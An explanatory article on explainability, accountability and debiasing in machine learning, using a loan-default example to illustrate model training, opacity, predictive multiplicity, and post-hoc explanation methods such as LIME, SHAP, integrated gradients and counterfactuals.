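# Explainability, accountability and debiasing as ethical principles for machine learning

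## Learned systems and what the three principles ask of them

Explainability, accountability and debiasing are three ethical principles for machine learning, in which programs get their decision rules from data rather than from a person. Banks use such programs to decide who gets a loan, public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and employers to sort job applications. Explainability requires that people can get reasons for a decision, accountability that somebody answers for it, and debiasing that whoever builds or runs the system removes unjustified differences between groups. Officials and lenders faced versions of all three requirements long before computers. The requirements are harder to meet for learned systems, which get their rules from training, partly because of how training works.

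### Training a model to predict default

Take a lender that wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. It has records of past loans, and for each loan it knows some facts about the borrower at the time of application (the inputs) and whether the borrower later defaulted (the outcome). A model is a formula that turns inputs into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. One of the simplest models, logistic regression, multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability of default p between 0 and 1:

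s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose there are two inputs, debt as a share of income and the number of payments missed in the past year, and the parameters are currently b = −4, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.6. For a borrower with debts of half her income and two missed payments, s is −1.8 and the predicted chance of default is 14 per cent.

Training needs a measure of how wrong such a prediction is. A common one, log loss, equals −ln p if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if she repaid. For this borrower the error is 0.15 if she repaid and 1.95 if she defaulted. If she defaulted, the training procedure moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by a step proportional to the gap between outcome and prediction (1 − 0.14 = 0.86) and to the input that the parameter multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on missed payments rises from 0.6 to 0.77, the other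 two parameters change slightly, and the prediction for an identical borrower rises to 21 per cent. The procedure repeats this over thousands of records, many times, until the average error stops falling. The lender then tests the model on loans it kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them and still fail on new applicants. A neural network feeds the outputs of many such sums into further sums and may have millions of parameters instead of three, but it is trained in the same way.

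The lender's staff still decide which records to use, which inputs to give the model, what counts as default, and the predicted risk above which the lender refuses an application. If that cut-off is 15 per cent, the single adjustment above turns an approval into a refusal for the next applicant with the same figures, even though nobody at the lender decided that missed payments should count for more.

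### What a written rule supplied

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, software applies a rule that people wrote, such as refusing a loan to anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. In the second, software learns to imitate past human judgments, as when a model grades essays by reproducing teachers' marks. In the third, which the chapter calls predictive optimization, the rule itself comes from a search for whatever predicts a chosen outcome. A model that predicts loan defaults is an example of this third kind.

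Under the 40 per cent rule, staff can tell a refused applicant which clause ruled her out and what the clause is for. The only justification for a learned weight is that it helped lower the error on past loans. That is still a reason, and hand-made rules are not always better justified. The chapter cites work by Johnson and Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and seldom stated their reasons, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. Training a model at least forces an organisation to name its target, but the target justifies the rule as a whole, and the applicant wants to know about her own case.

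A credit committee argued over the 40 per cent in the written rule, somebody signed it off, and the same people could change it. With a learned rule, people argue over the choice of target instead, and the weights follow from the data. Leslie (2019) warns in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, that so many people share in designing, producing and running these systems that it may be difficult to pinpoint who is accountable.

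Learned systems also remove a check on discrimination. If a written rule treats applicants from certain districts worse, a colleague, a lawyer or a regulator may read it. A trained model gives a district weight because it helped to predict default, and nobody writes a rule that others could review. Deleting protected attributes, the characteristics such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment, does not restore this check. The textbook's *Introduction* describes a model that scores résumés for a programming job without seeing gender. The age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, so it is a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. It also bears on suitability for the job, so the employer cannot simply discard it. The training procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect knowledge from patterns that reflect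 stereotypes.

Automated decisions can also fail when people write the rules. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters over some twenty years on the strength of flawed software of this kind. Learned rules can also be an improvement. The same *Introduction* cites a 2002 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn in which automated underwriting of mortgages was both more accurate and less racially disparate. Defenders of learned systems can add that human minds are hard to inspect too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* has a good answer to this. Institutions seldom left credit, hiring or admissions to one person's judgment. They used written criteria, stated reasons and chances to challenge the decision because individual officials are inscrutable and make mistakes. An organisation that replaces those procedures with a model has to find another way to provide the same safeguards.

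### The principles as duties

The duties usually fall on the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. A bank that trains its own loan-default model is both, while one that buys scores from a specialist firm is only the deployer.

Explainability is the principle that people should be able to get reasons for a system's decision that are true of the system and that they can use. A deployer, such as a bank, owes these reasons to the person it has decided about, and the system's provider owes the deployer the information needed to give them. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016), a statement by thirteen researchers from universities and industry, describes the duty as explaining decisions, and the data behind them, "in non-technical terms". The duty is hard to meet for large neural networks because of their opacity,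 which means that people cannot follow why a network gives its outputs even with full access to it.

Transparency is a different and weaker requirement. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill in treating it as disclosure. An organisation meets it by releasing information of a specified type, whether or not anyone can understand it. A lender that published all its parameters would be transparent but would have explained nothing to the woman with two missed payments. On their account, an explanation has to fit its audience, so the person giving it needs to know exactly what the listener wants explained and why. A regulator checking the model needs a different explanation from an applicant deciding whether to apply again.

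Accountability is a relation in which an actor, here the provider or the deployer, must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee. The person harmed benefits from this relation but often lacks the power to enforce it. Legal liability, the obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty, overlaps with accountability but is not the same. An insurer may settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong, and the head of an agency may have to justify a failed system in public and lose the post even though no court finds a breach of law. In a 2016 article reposted by The Living Library, members of the group behind the *Principles* made a similar distinction about their own term, responsibility. They meant a person with the authority to deal with a system's harmful effects in good time, and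 added that this was "not a statement about legal responsibility". The *Principles* also reject "The algorithm did it" as an excuse, even where the rule came from machine learning.

Debiasing, unlike the other two principles, is an activity. It means changing the data, the training or the outputs so that a system comes closer to a chosen fairness definition, a formal condition on how decisions or errors may differ between groups or individuals. Fairness is the standard that debiasing aims to meet. Behind both is a duty that provider and deployer owe to everyone the system judges, to remove differences between groups that they cannot justify. The distinction matters because a debiased system can meet the chosen definition and still be unfair. The definition may be wrong for the case, and the available definitions conflict with one another. People may also object to how the system will be used.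 Equalising the error rates of facial analysis across racial groups does not address the fear that the police will use it for oppression. The word "bias" can also cause confusion, since statisticians apply it to any estimate that is off in a consistent direction. A model that puts every applicant's risk two points too low is biased in that sense, regardless of how it affects any group.

### Where the principles came from

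Researchers brought these concerns together in 2014 at a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. The organisers were responding to a White House report on big data from the same year, which had warned that decisions based on data could discriminate unintentionally and had expressed alarm at an "impenetrable set of algorithms". They asked colleagues for formal fairness properties, accurate classifiers that people could interpret, and practical ways to test whether a classifier complies with a policy. The workshop series led to a conference in 2018, which joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

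*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared 47 principles from six prominent documents on AI with the four commonly used in bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. It found that the four covered most of what the documents proposed, and it added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). It argued that the other principles depend on this one. For instance, holding a lender to account for an unjust refusal requires some understanding of why the loan was refused. This is a good reason to pursue intelligibility and accountability together, but a weaker one for treating them as a single principle, because a lender may name the responsible manager without knowing why the model refused, or publish a faithful account of the model without naming anyone.

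Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 AI ethics guidelines, 88 per cent of them from after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. No principle appeared in all 84. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of what users want from AI systems, still builds on the same eleven principles.

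These counts are good evidence that the guidelines share a vocabulary but much weaker evidence that they agree. The category "transparency" covers both explainability and plain disclosure, and the documents differ over what to disclose, from source code to a system's limitations to investments in AI. "Justice and fairness" includes diversity, access and redress as well as the mitigation of bias, so the figure of 68 does not show how many issuers wanted debiasing. Private companies referred to discrimination significantly less than to fairness or bias. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely define responsibility and accountability, and that the parties they hold responsible range from developers and designers to "institutions" and "industry". The sample was also lopsided, as issuers in the United States and Britain produced more than a third of it and no African or South American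 country appeared in its own right. *From What to How* (Morley and colleagues, 2019) compared several sets of principles and called the consensus fragile because every set uses slightly different terms. *AI4People* uses the term "explicability" for what the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, splits between explainability and accountability, while a set of principles from Beijing places it under the heading "Be Ethical".

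### Whether principles are too thin

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, uses the comparison with medical ethics to argue against relying on principles alone. Principles work in medicine, as far as they do, because the profession and the law support them. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, whereas developers in private firms owe their principal duty to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, revised after its own scandals, and established ways of turning general commitments into practical rules. Licensing boards and malpractice law enforce those rules, so a doctor who breaks them may lose the right to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

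The philosophical part of Mittelstadt's argument is that words like "fairness" are "essentially contested concepts", which people interpret differently, and in good faith, according to their wider political and moral beliefs. Two lenders can sign the same commitment to fair lending and each regard the other's system as a breach of it. Their agreement on the principle does not justify either system, because every step from principle to norm to technical requirement involves a new moral choice that needs its own defence. Signing is also easy and gives legislators a reason to delay regulation. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professional codes in general, which found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. The claim that AI lacks binding law is dated now that the European Union has adopted its AI Act,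 in 2024, but the point about contested words does not depend on the law.

The best reply is to turn the principles into duties that someone can check. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) grant that AI principles are vague but propose using them as the standard for an internal audit. Before a company releases a model, its auditors ask how the system could fail each principle the company has declared. Diakopoulos and colleagues had already supplied such questions in the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, such as who is responsible if the product harms users, and who has the power to order changes before and after launch. Under fairness, they tell developers to calculate error rates and types for different sub-populations. They want developers to write down the answers at the design stage, revisit them before and after launch, and publish them once the system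 is live. For the lender, "we lend fairly" would become a table showing how many applicants in each group the model marks for refusal even though they would have repaid.

This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of disagreement. Whoever picks the table also picks a meaning of fairness, and the thirteen researchers say they left some of their terms under-specified so that the principles would apply broadly. In an internal audit, the company also chooses the test, grades it and decides what happens if the system fails. Mittelstadt does not want to abandon principles either, and his proposals aim to fix this weakness. They include documentation of models and datasets, independent ethical audits, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for policing.

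## How a trained network becomes opaque

Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or agency may keep its system secret, for instance to protect a commercial advantage. The people it affects may lack the skill to read code. And the learned rule may match human reasoning poorly, because training adjusts a very large number of parameters together, while people reason with a few considerations they can name.

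A lender can end the secrecy by publishing its network, and an applicant can make up for a lack of skill by learning to program or hiring a programmer. Neither step removes the mismatch, which the network's own engineers also face. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second and were considering using deep learning to choose which ones. They had access to the software and the skill to inspect it, yet some called the change "a nightmare" because they could not have reconstructed why it discarded a collision.

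### Inputs without a fixed effect

In the lender's logistic regression, each missed payment adds 0.6 to the total s, whatever else is true of the borrower. A neural network first passes the inputs through intermediate units. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with two such units, where d is debt as a share of income and m is the number of missed payments:

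u₁ = max(0, m + 4d − 3)

u₂ = max(0, m − 4d)

s = b + u₁ − 0.5u₂

For a borrower with debts of three-quarters of her income, a second missed payment raises u₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves u₂ at zero, so s rises by 1, which counts against her. For a borrower with debts of a quarter of his income, a second missed payment leaves u₁ at zero and raises u₂ from 0 to 1, so s falls by 0.5, which counts in his favour.

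People can handle a few interactions between inputs, and written lending rules often contain some. But a single layer of twenty units, fed by twenty inputs, can switch on and off in more than a million combinations, each of which gives the inputs a different set of weights. A lender can work out how a missed payment affected one applicant's score, or its average effect, but no single figure describes its effect for every applicant.

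### Concepts that share units

It is hard to make sense of the network one unit at a time because many units respond to several unrelated things, rather than to a single concept such as unstable employment or a recent house move. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that some units in the networks studied do match a clear concept, but that this seems rare in large language models. One proposed explanation for the mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept gets its own pattern of activity across the units, and the patterns overlap.

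An example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, fits three concepts into two units. With concepts that a lender might care about, the patterns could be as follows:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs recently | 1 | 0 |
| Moved house recently | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Runs a business | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activity of each unit by the matching number in that concept's row, adds the two products, and treats a negative result as zero. If a borrower has moved house and neither of the other concepts applies, the units' activities are −0.5 and 0.87. The test for moving house gives 1, and the other two tests give −0.5, which becomes zero. The two units have stored three concepts without error, but neither unit has a meaning of its own, because unit A responds to all three concepts and the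 house move affects both units. If all three concepts apply to a borrower, the patterns cancel out and both activities are zero, exactly as they would be if none applied.

Training can still favour such a scheme, because collisions are rare when the concepts are rare. Shi and colleagues work this out for one unit and two independent concepts. Suppose each concept is true of 5 per cent of applicants. If the unit stores one and ignores the other, the average squared error is 0.05. If it stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, it fails only for the 0.25 per cent of applicants to whom both apply, and the error falls to 0.005. Elhage and colleagues saw this switch when they trained small networks with two dimensions to represent five concepts of varying importance. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent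 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Units that respond to several concepts also do not prove superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network with room for every concept can still spread each one over several units. In both cases, an engineer who inspects the units one by one will learn little, so researchers who study how networks work internally now look for patterns across many units.

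### Patterns that match no human concept

Some of what a network learns is easy to understand once someone finds it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors already thought cancerous. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images of what an image classifier had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, and found forearms and biceps attached. The researchers treated the arms as an error, but Creel notes that this judgment rested on their own idea of what a dumbbell is.

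A network may also rely on patterns that people have no name for. According to Creel, diagnostic networks may weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, which differ in kind from the symptoms a doctor would give as reasons. A lender's network might likewise refuse applicants when a weighted mixture of 300 account details passes a threshold. The mixture may predict default very well, but the lender can describe it only by giving the formula or a simpler approximation. This kind of opacity may shrink as people learn new concepts. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and might rely on a chemical structure that scientists do not understand at first.

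### Equally accurate models that disagree

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), Breiman observed it in linear regression and decision trees as well as in small neural networks. Researchers now define a Rashomon set, which contains every model f whose error is within a tolerance ε of the error of the best model f*:

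error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

Models in this set may decide every case alike and differ only in which inputs they rely on. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) distinguishes this from predictive multiplicity, in which models decide the same person's case differently. Such disagreement can arise wherever models make mistakes, because different models can be wrong about different people. If two models are each wrong about 20 applicants in 100, they may be wrong about the same 20 and never disagree, or about two separate groups of 20 and disagree about 40 applicants.

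Engineers can produce different models for the same task by choosing different data, inputs or model types. Models can also differ by chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two runs on identical data can therefore produce models that disagree. A logistic regression with fixed inputs normally has a single best set of weights, so the starting point does not affect the result.

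D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 American veterans. The versions differed only in the type of unit and in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Their scores on the ordinary test ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have had little effect on a network that had learned only about kidneys, but performance dropped by different amounts in different versions. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records. The experiment compares each network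 with itself on altered records, so it does not measure how often two networks disagree about the same patient, but it does show that networks with equal test scores can base their decisions on different information. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps scored just as well as the others, so the networks did not need them to be equally accurate.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure of disagreement about one person, the conflict ratio. If n₁ models in the set would refuse her and n₀ would approve her, the ratio is

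c = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The disagreement score is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. An experiment on American survey data compared several ways of finding rival models, training 253 decision trees each time to predict whether a person had a job. Trees trained on one fixed sample of 7,000 records revealed the fewest contested cases, and trees trained on fresh or resampled records revealed more. A lender that reruns its training on the same file will therefore underestimate how many cases are contested. However, the best tree in the experiment was right 77.6 per cent of the time, and any tree within ten percentage points of it counted as comparable. A lender could reasonably deny that a model with 68 per cent accuracy is a rival to one with 78. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) leaves the choice of tolerance to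 each application.

In practice, models with similar accuracy may disagree much less than is mathematically possible. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data from about 17,500 releases, they built many scorecards with similar accuracy but different weights. These agreed about individual prisoners far more often than in the theoretical worst case. The scorecards were all of one simple type, and each input had to raise or lower the risk score as prison staff would expect. These constraints probably increased agreement, so the result may not extend to neural networks. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun which found that predictions vary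 most near the cut-off, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cautions that multiplicity is not inherently bad. A lender with many equally accurate models can choose one that is simpler or discriminates less without losing accuracy. But it then has to justify that choice, and it can no longer tell every rejected applicant that the data required the decision. Given the lender's choice of target and inputs, that statement is close to true for an applicant whom nearly all the accurate models would reject. If the models disagree about her, the data supported approval just as well, and a random seed or an engineer's habit may have decided the outcome.

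Every rule is arbitrary at the edges, since the credit committee could have set its limit at 41 per cent of income instead of 40. But an applicant at 40.5 per cent can see that she exceeded the limit, and the committee can defend setting it there. With a trained network, nobody knows which applicants were refused because of the choice of model until someone trains the rival models and compares their decisions.

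### Knowing the mechanism and having a reason

Anyone who has a network's weights can trace the calculation that led from an applicant's figures to a refusal. With a million parameters, this takes roughly a million multiplications. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly a year of eight-hour days to reproduce the computer's result. The clerk would then know every step of the calculation in this one case, but still could not say what rule the applicant fell under.

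Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data involved. An engineer needs run transparency to discover, for example, that cosmic rays have corrupted a balloon-borne telescope's readings, because examining the code would not reveal it.

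A lender that uses a neural network can have run transparency, because it can log every input and calculation. It also has structural transparency in a limited sense, because it can see how the units connect and follow their outputs from layer to layer. It knows the rule by which training adjusted the weights, but it lacks functional transparency of the rule that training produced. Tracing more cases will not necessarily provide this, because, as Creel argues, an otherwise incomprehensible model may contain a few paths that are easy to follow.

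Even functional transparency does not provide a reason for a decision, meaning a consideration that counts in its favour and that people can weigh and dispute. Suppose the engineers discover that the network marks down applicants who fill in the form at night. They now know part of the rule, but a refused applicant can fairly ask why the hour should matter. The lender might answer that people who apply at night default more often, and the two could then argue about whether that is an acceptable ground for refusing her. They can have that argument only if someone has found out that the hour counted.

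Opacity comes in degrees. Suppose a scorecard gives two points for each missed payment and three for debts above 40 per cent of income, and refuses anyone with five points or more. The woman with debts of half her income and two missed payments scores seven. She can check the sum and see that with debts below 40 per cent she would have scored four and got the loan. RisCanvi, a logistic regression with 43 inputs, is harder to follow, although each input still has a fixed effect on the total. A network with millions of parameters is far harder. But even a readable rule can be one of many. The rival models that Singh and Castillo found were all scorecards, so a lender could show the woman exactly how she scored seven and still have no good reason for choosing that scorecard over an equally accurate one that would have approved her.

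## Explaining a single decision after the fact

A lender that keeps an opaque neural network can still try to explain each refusal individually. A separate method produces this after-the-fact, or "post-hoc", explanation once the model has decided. Most such methods feed altered versions of the application into the model and summarise how the score changes. Every summary leaves something out, so the main worry is faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what produced the output.

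A small example shows how the methods work. A lender scores applicants on two yes/no inputs, having a steady job and having no debts, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. Half the applicants have a steady job, half have no debts, and the two are independent.

| | Has debts | No debts |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job | 20 | 30 |
| Steady job | 40 | 80 |

An applicant with debts and a steady job scores 40, against an average of 42.5, and the lender refuses her. In this example, the lender could show her the table of scores. With twenty yes/no inputs, the table would have more than a million entries, so she would need a summary.

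### Fitting a simple formula to nearby cases

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model around one case with a formula that a person can read. It makes many copies of the application with some inputs changed at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a weighted sum g, limited to a few inputs, that minimises

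Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, D is the distance between the copy and the real application, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The weights in g are the explanation, so LIME is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in the output.

The user has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation even though the model stays the same. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, LIME assigns +30 to the applicant's job and −30 to her debts. If all copies count equally, the figures are +35 and −25, and the job looks more important. If only the closest copies count, the figures approach +20 and −40, and the debts look more important.

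Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words to classify a product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. But these models were simple regressions and decision trees that a person could have read directly. The researchers acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully, and they suggest reporting how well the sum fits.

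### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. With M inputs in all, the share of input i is

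φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This equals the average amount that input i adds over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

In the example, v is 42.5 with no inputs fixed, 60 with only the job fixed, 30 with only the debts fixed, and 40 with both fixed. The job adds 17.5 if it is fixed first and 10 if it is fixed second, so its share is the average, +13.75. The debts subtract 12.5 if they are fixed first and 20 if they are fixed second, so their share is −16.25. The two shares add up to −2.5, which is 40 minus 42.5.

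Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to give each input one number while meeting three conditions. The numbers must account for the whole score, missing inputs must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem does not specify how to compute v. Lundberg and Lee define it as an average over people who really share the fixed values, but to simplify the calculation they let the remaining inputs vary independently. That makes no difference here, but in real data, where people with steady jobs tend to have higher incomes, the shortcut averages over combinations that hardly occur. Exact calculation also needs v for every set of inputs, and twenty inputs have over a million sets, so general-purpose versions rely on samples.

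### Following the slope of a network

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Take the small lending network from earlier, where d is debt as a share of income, m is the number of missed payments, and a higher total s means a higher risk of default:

s = b + max(0, m + 4d − 3) − 0.5 max(0, m − 4d)

For a borrower with debts of 40 per cent of her income and one missed payment, both units output zero, and small changes to the inputs leave them at zero. A second missed payment would raise her total by 0.4, but the gradient is zero for both inputs, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

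Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), avoids this problem by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the real case x:

attribution to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. If a borrower has two missed payments and debts equal to three-quarters of her income, and the baseline has neither, s rises by 2, with 0.8 attributed to the missed payments and 1.2 to the debts. If the baseline is instead someone with the same debts and no missed payments, the whole 2 is attributed to the missed payments. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Engineers display the result as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest attributions.

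Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that add up slopes along a single path, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. It can still disagree with SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley's formula splits it equally. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

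### Finding the smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a statement, they hold the model f fixed and search for an altered application x′ that solves

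min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score y′, and the second penalises moving far from the real application x. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The suggested distance d is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

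The applicant in the example would score 80 without her debts and 20 without her job, so her counterfactual is "clear your debts".

The choice of distance affects counterfactuals, as the choice of σ affects LIME. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. With unadjusted distances, a white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that usually stops at 4. Adjusting the distances for each input's spread changed this to a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. For black students, the counterfactuals included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues caution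 that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, because a single one may involve changing something the person cannot change.

### Two models with the same explanation

Now suppose the lender had used a different model.

| Applicant | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job, has debts | 20 | 5 |
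| No steady job, no debts | 30 | 60 |
| Steady job, has debts | 40 | 40 |
| Steady job, no debts | 80 | 65 |

Both models give the applicant with a job and debts a score of 40, against an average of 42.5. For both, SHAP attributes +13.75 to her job and −16.25 to her debts, and the counterfactual is to clear her debts. But only the second model approves an applicant with neither a job nor debts. If she plans to pay off her debts and then leave her job to retrain, she needs to know which model the lender uses, and she cannot learn that from the explanation.

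The reason is that each model has four scores, but her own score and the two SHAP values fix only three quantities. Taking 15 points off the first model's lowest and highest scores and adding 30 to its score for debt-free applicants without a job leaves her SHAP values unchanged. The counterfactual adds only that a debt-free applicant with a job gets at least 50. LIME happens to distinguish these two models, giving +25 and −35 for the second if each changed input halves a copy's weight. But its two weights and her score are again only three numbers, so other pairs of models would share them.

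Everything the lender told her is true of both models. The explanation rules out many other models, such as any with an average score of 60. It fails only when she uses it to predict how the model would treat a different case, including her own next year.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general theorem about this problem for tabular data, such as loan applications. They start with the class of models that the recipient considers possible, for instance all decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes/no questions. The applicant's score narrows this class to a set A, the models that would give her that score. The explanation narrows A to a set B, the models that would also produce the same explanation.

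The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants of some size, there is a positive probability that some model in A can produce a pattern of scores that no model in B can. It is uninformative if, for samples of every size, B allows every pattern that A allows. In that case, the explanation adds nothing to what she could already conclude with certainty about the sample from her own score.

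The theorem covers gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "the model refuses people with debts and an income below £20,000", together with the share of cases for which it holds.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the slope can change only at a limited rate |
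| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |

SHAP shows how this happens. A person's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact input value with her. If the inputs are precise measurements, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such person. A deep enough tree can then give the people in the sample any scores and still produce her SHAP values through the scores it gives people outside the sample. A tree of depth at most K sorts people into at most 2ᴷ groups, so once a sample includes someone from every group, there are no other scores left to adjust. In the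 two-model example there are only four kinds of applicant, so the SHAP values are informative by this definition, even though they don't answer the applicant's most pressing question.

SHAP explanations become less reliable when inputs are allowed to vary independently as a shortcut. If two inputs always move together, SHAP still uses the model's scores for combinations that never occur. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can then be uninformative even for models with a few coarse categories, because the scores for those combinations can be set to produce any SHAP values.

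A counterfactual is more informative if it is the closest case that gets a different decision. The applicant then knows that every case nearer to her own gets the same decision she did, which is informative even for very complex models. Anchors without exceptions are informative for a similar reason. But practical software finds counterfactuals by trial and improvement and does not guarantee that no closer one exists. A lender could still make an ordinary counterfactual informative by reporting the counterfactual's score and showing that scores cannot change faster than a stated rate.

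For the complex classes in the table, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. A lender could publish the SHAP values of all its past applicants and still rule out nothing about the scores of new ones.

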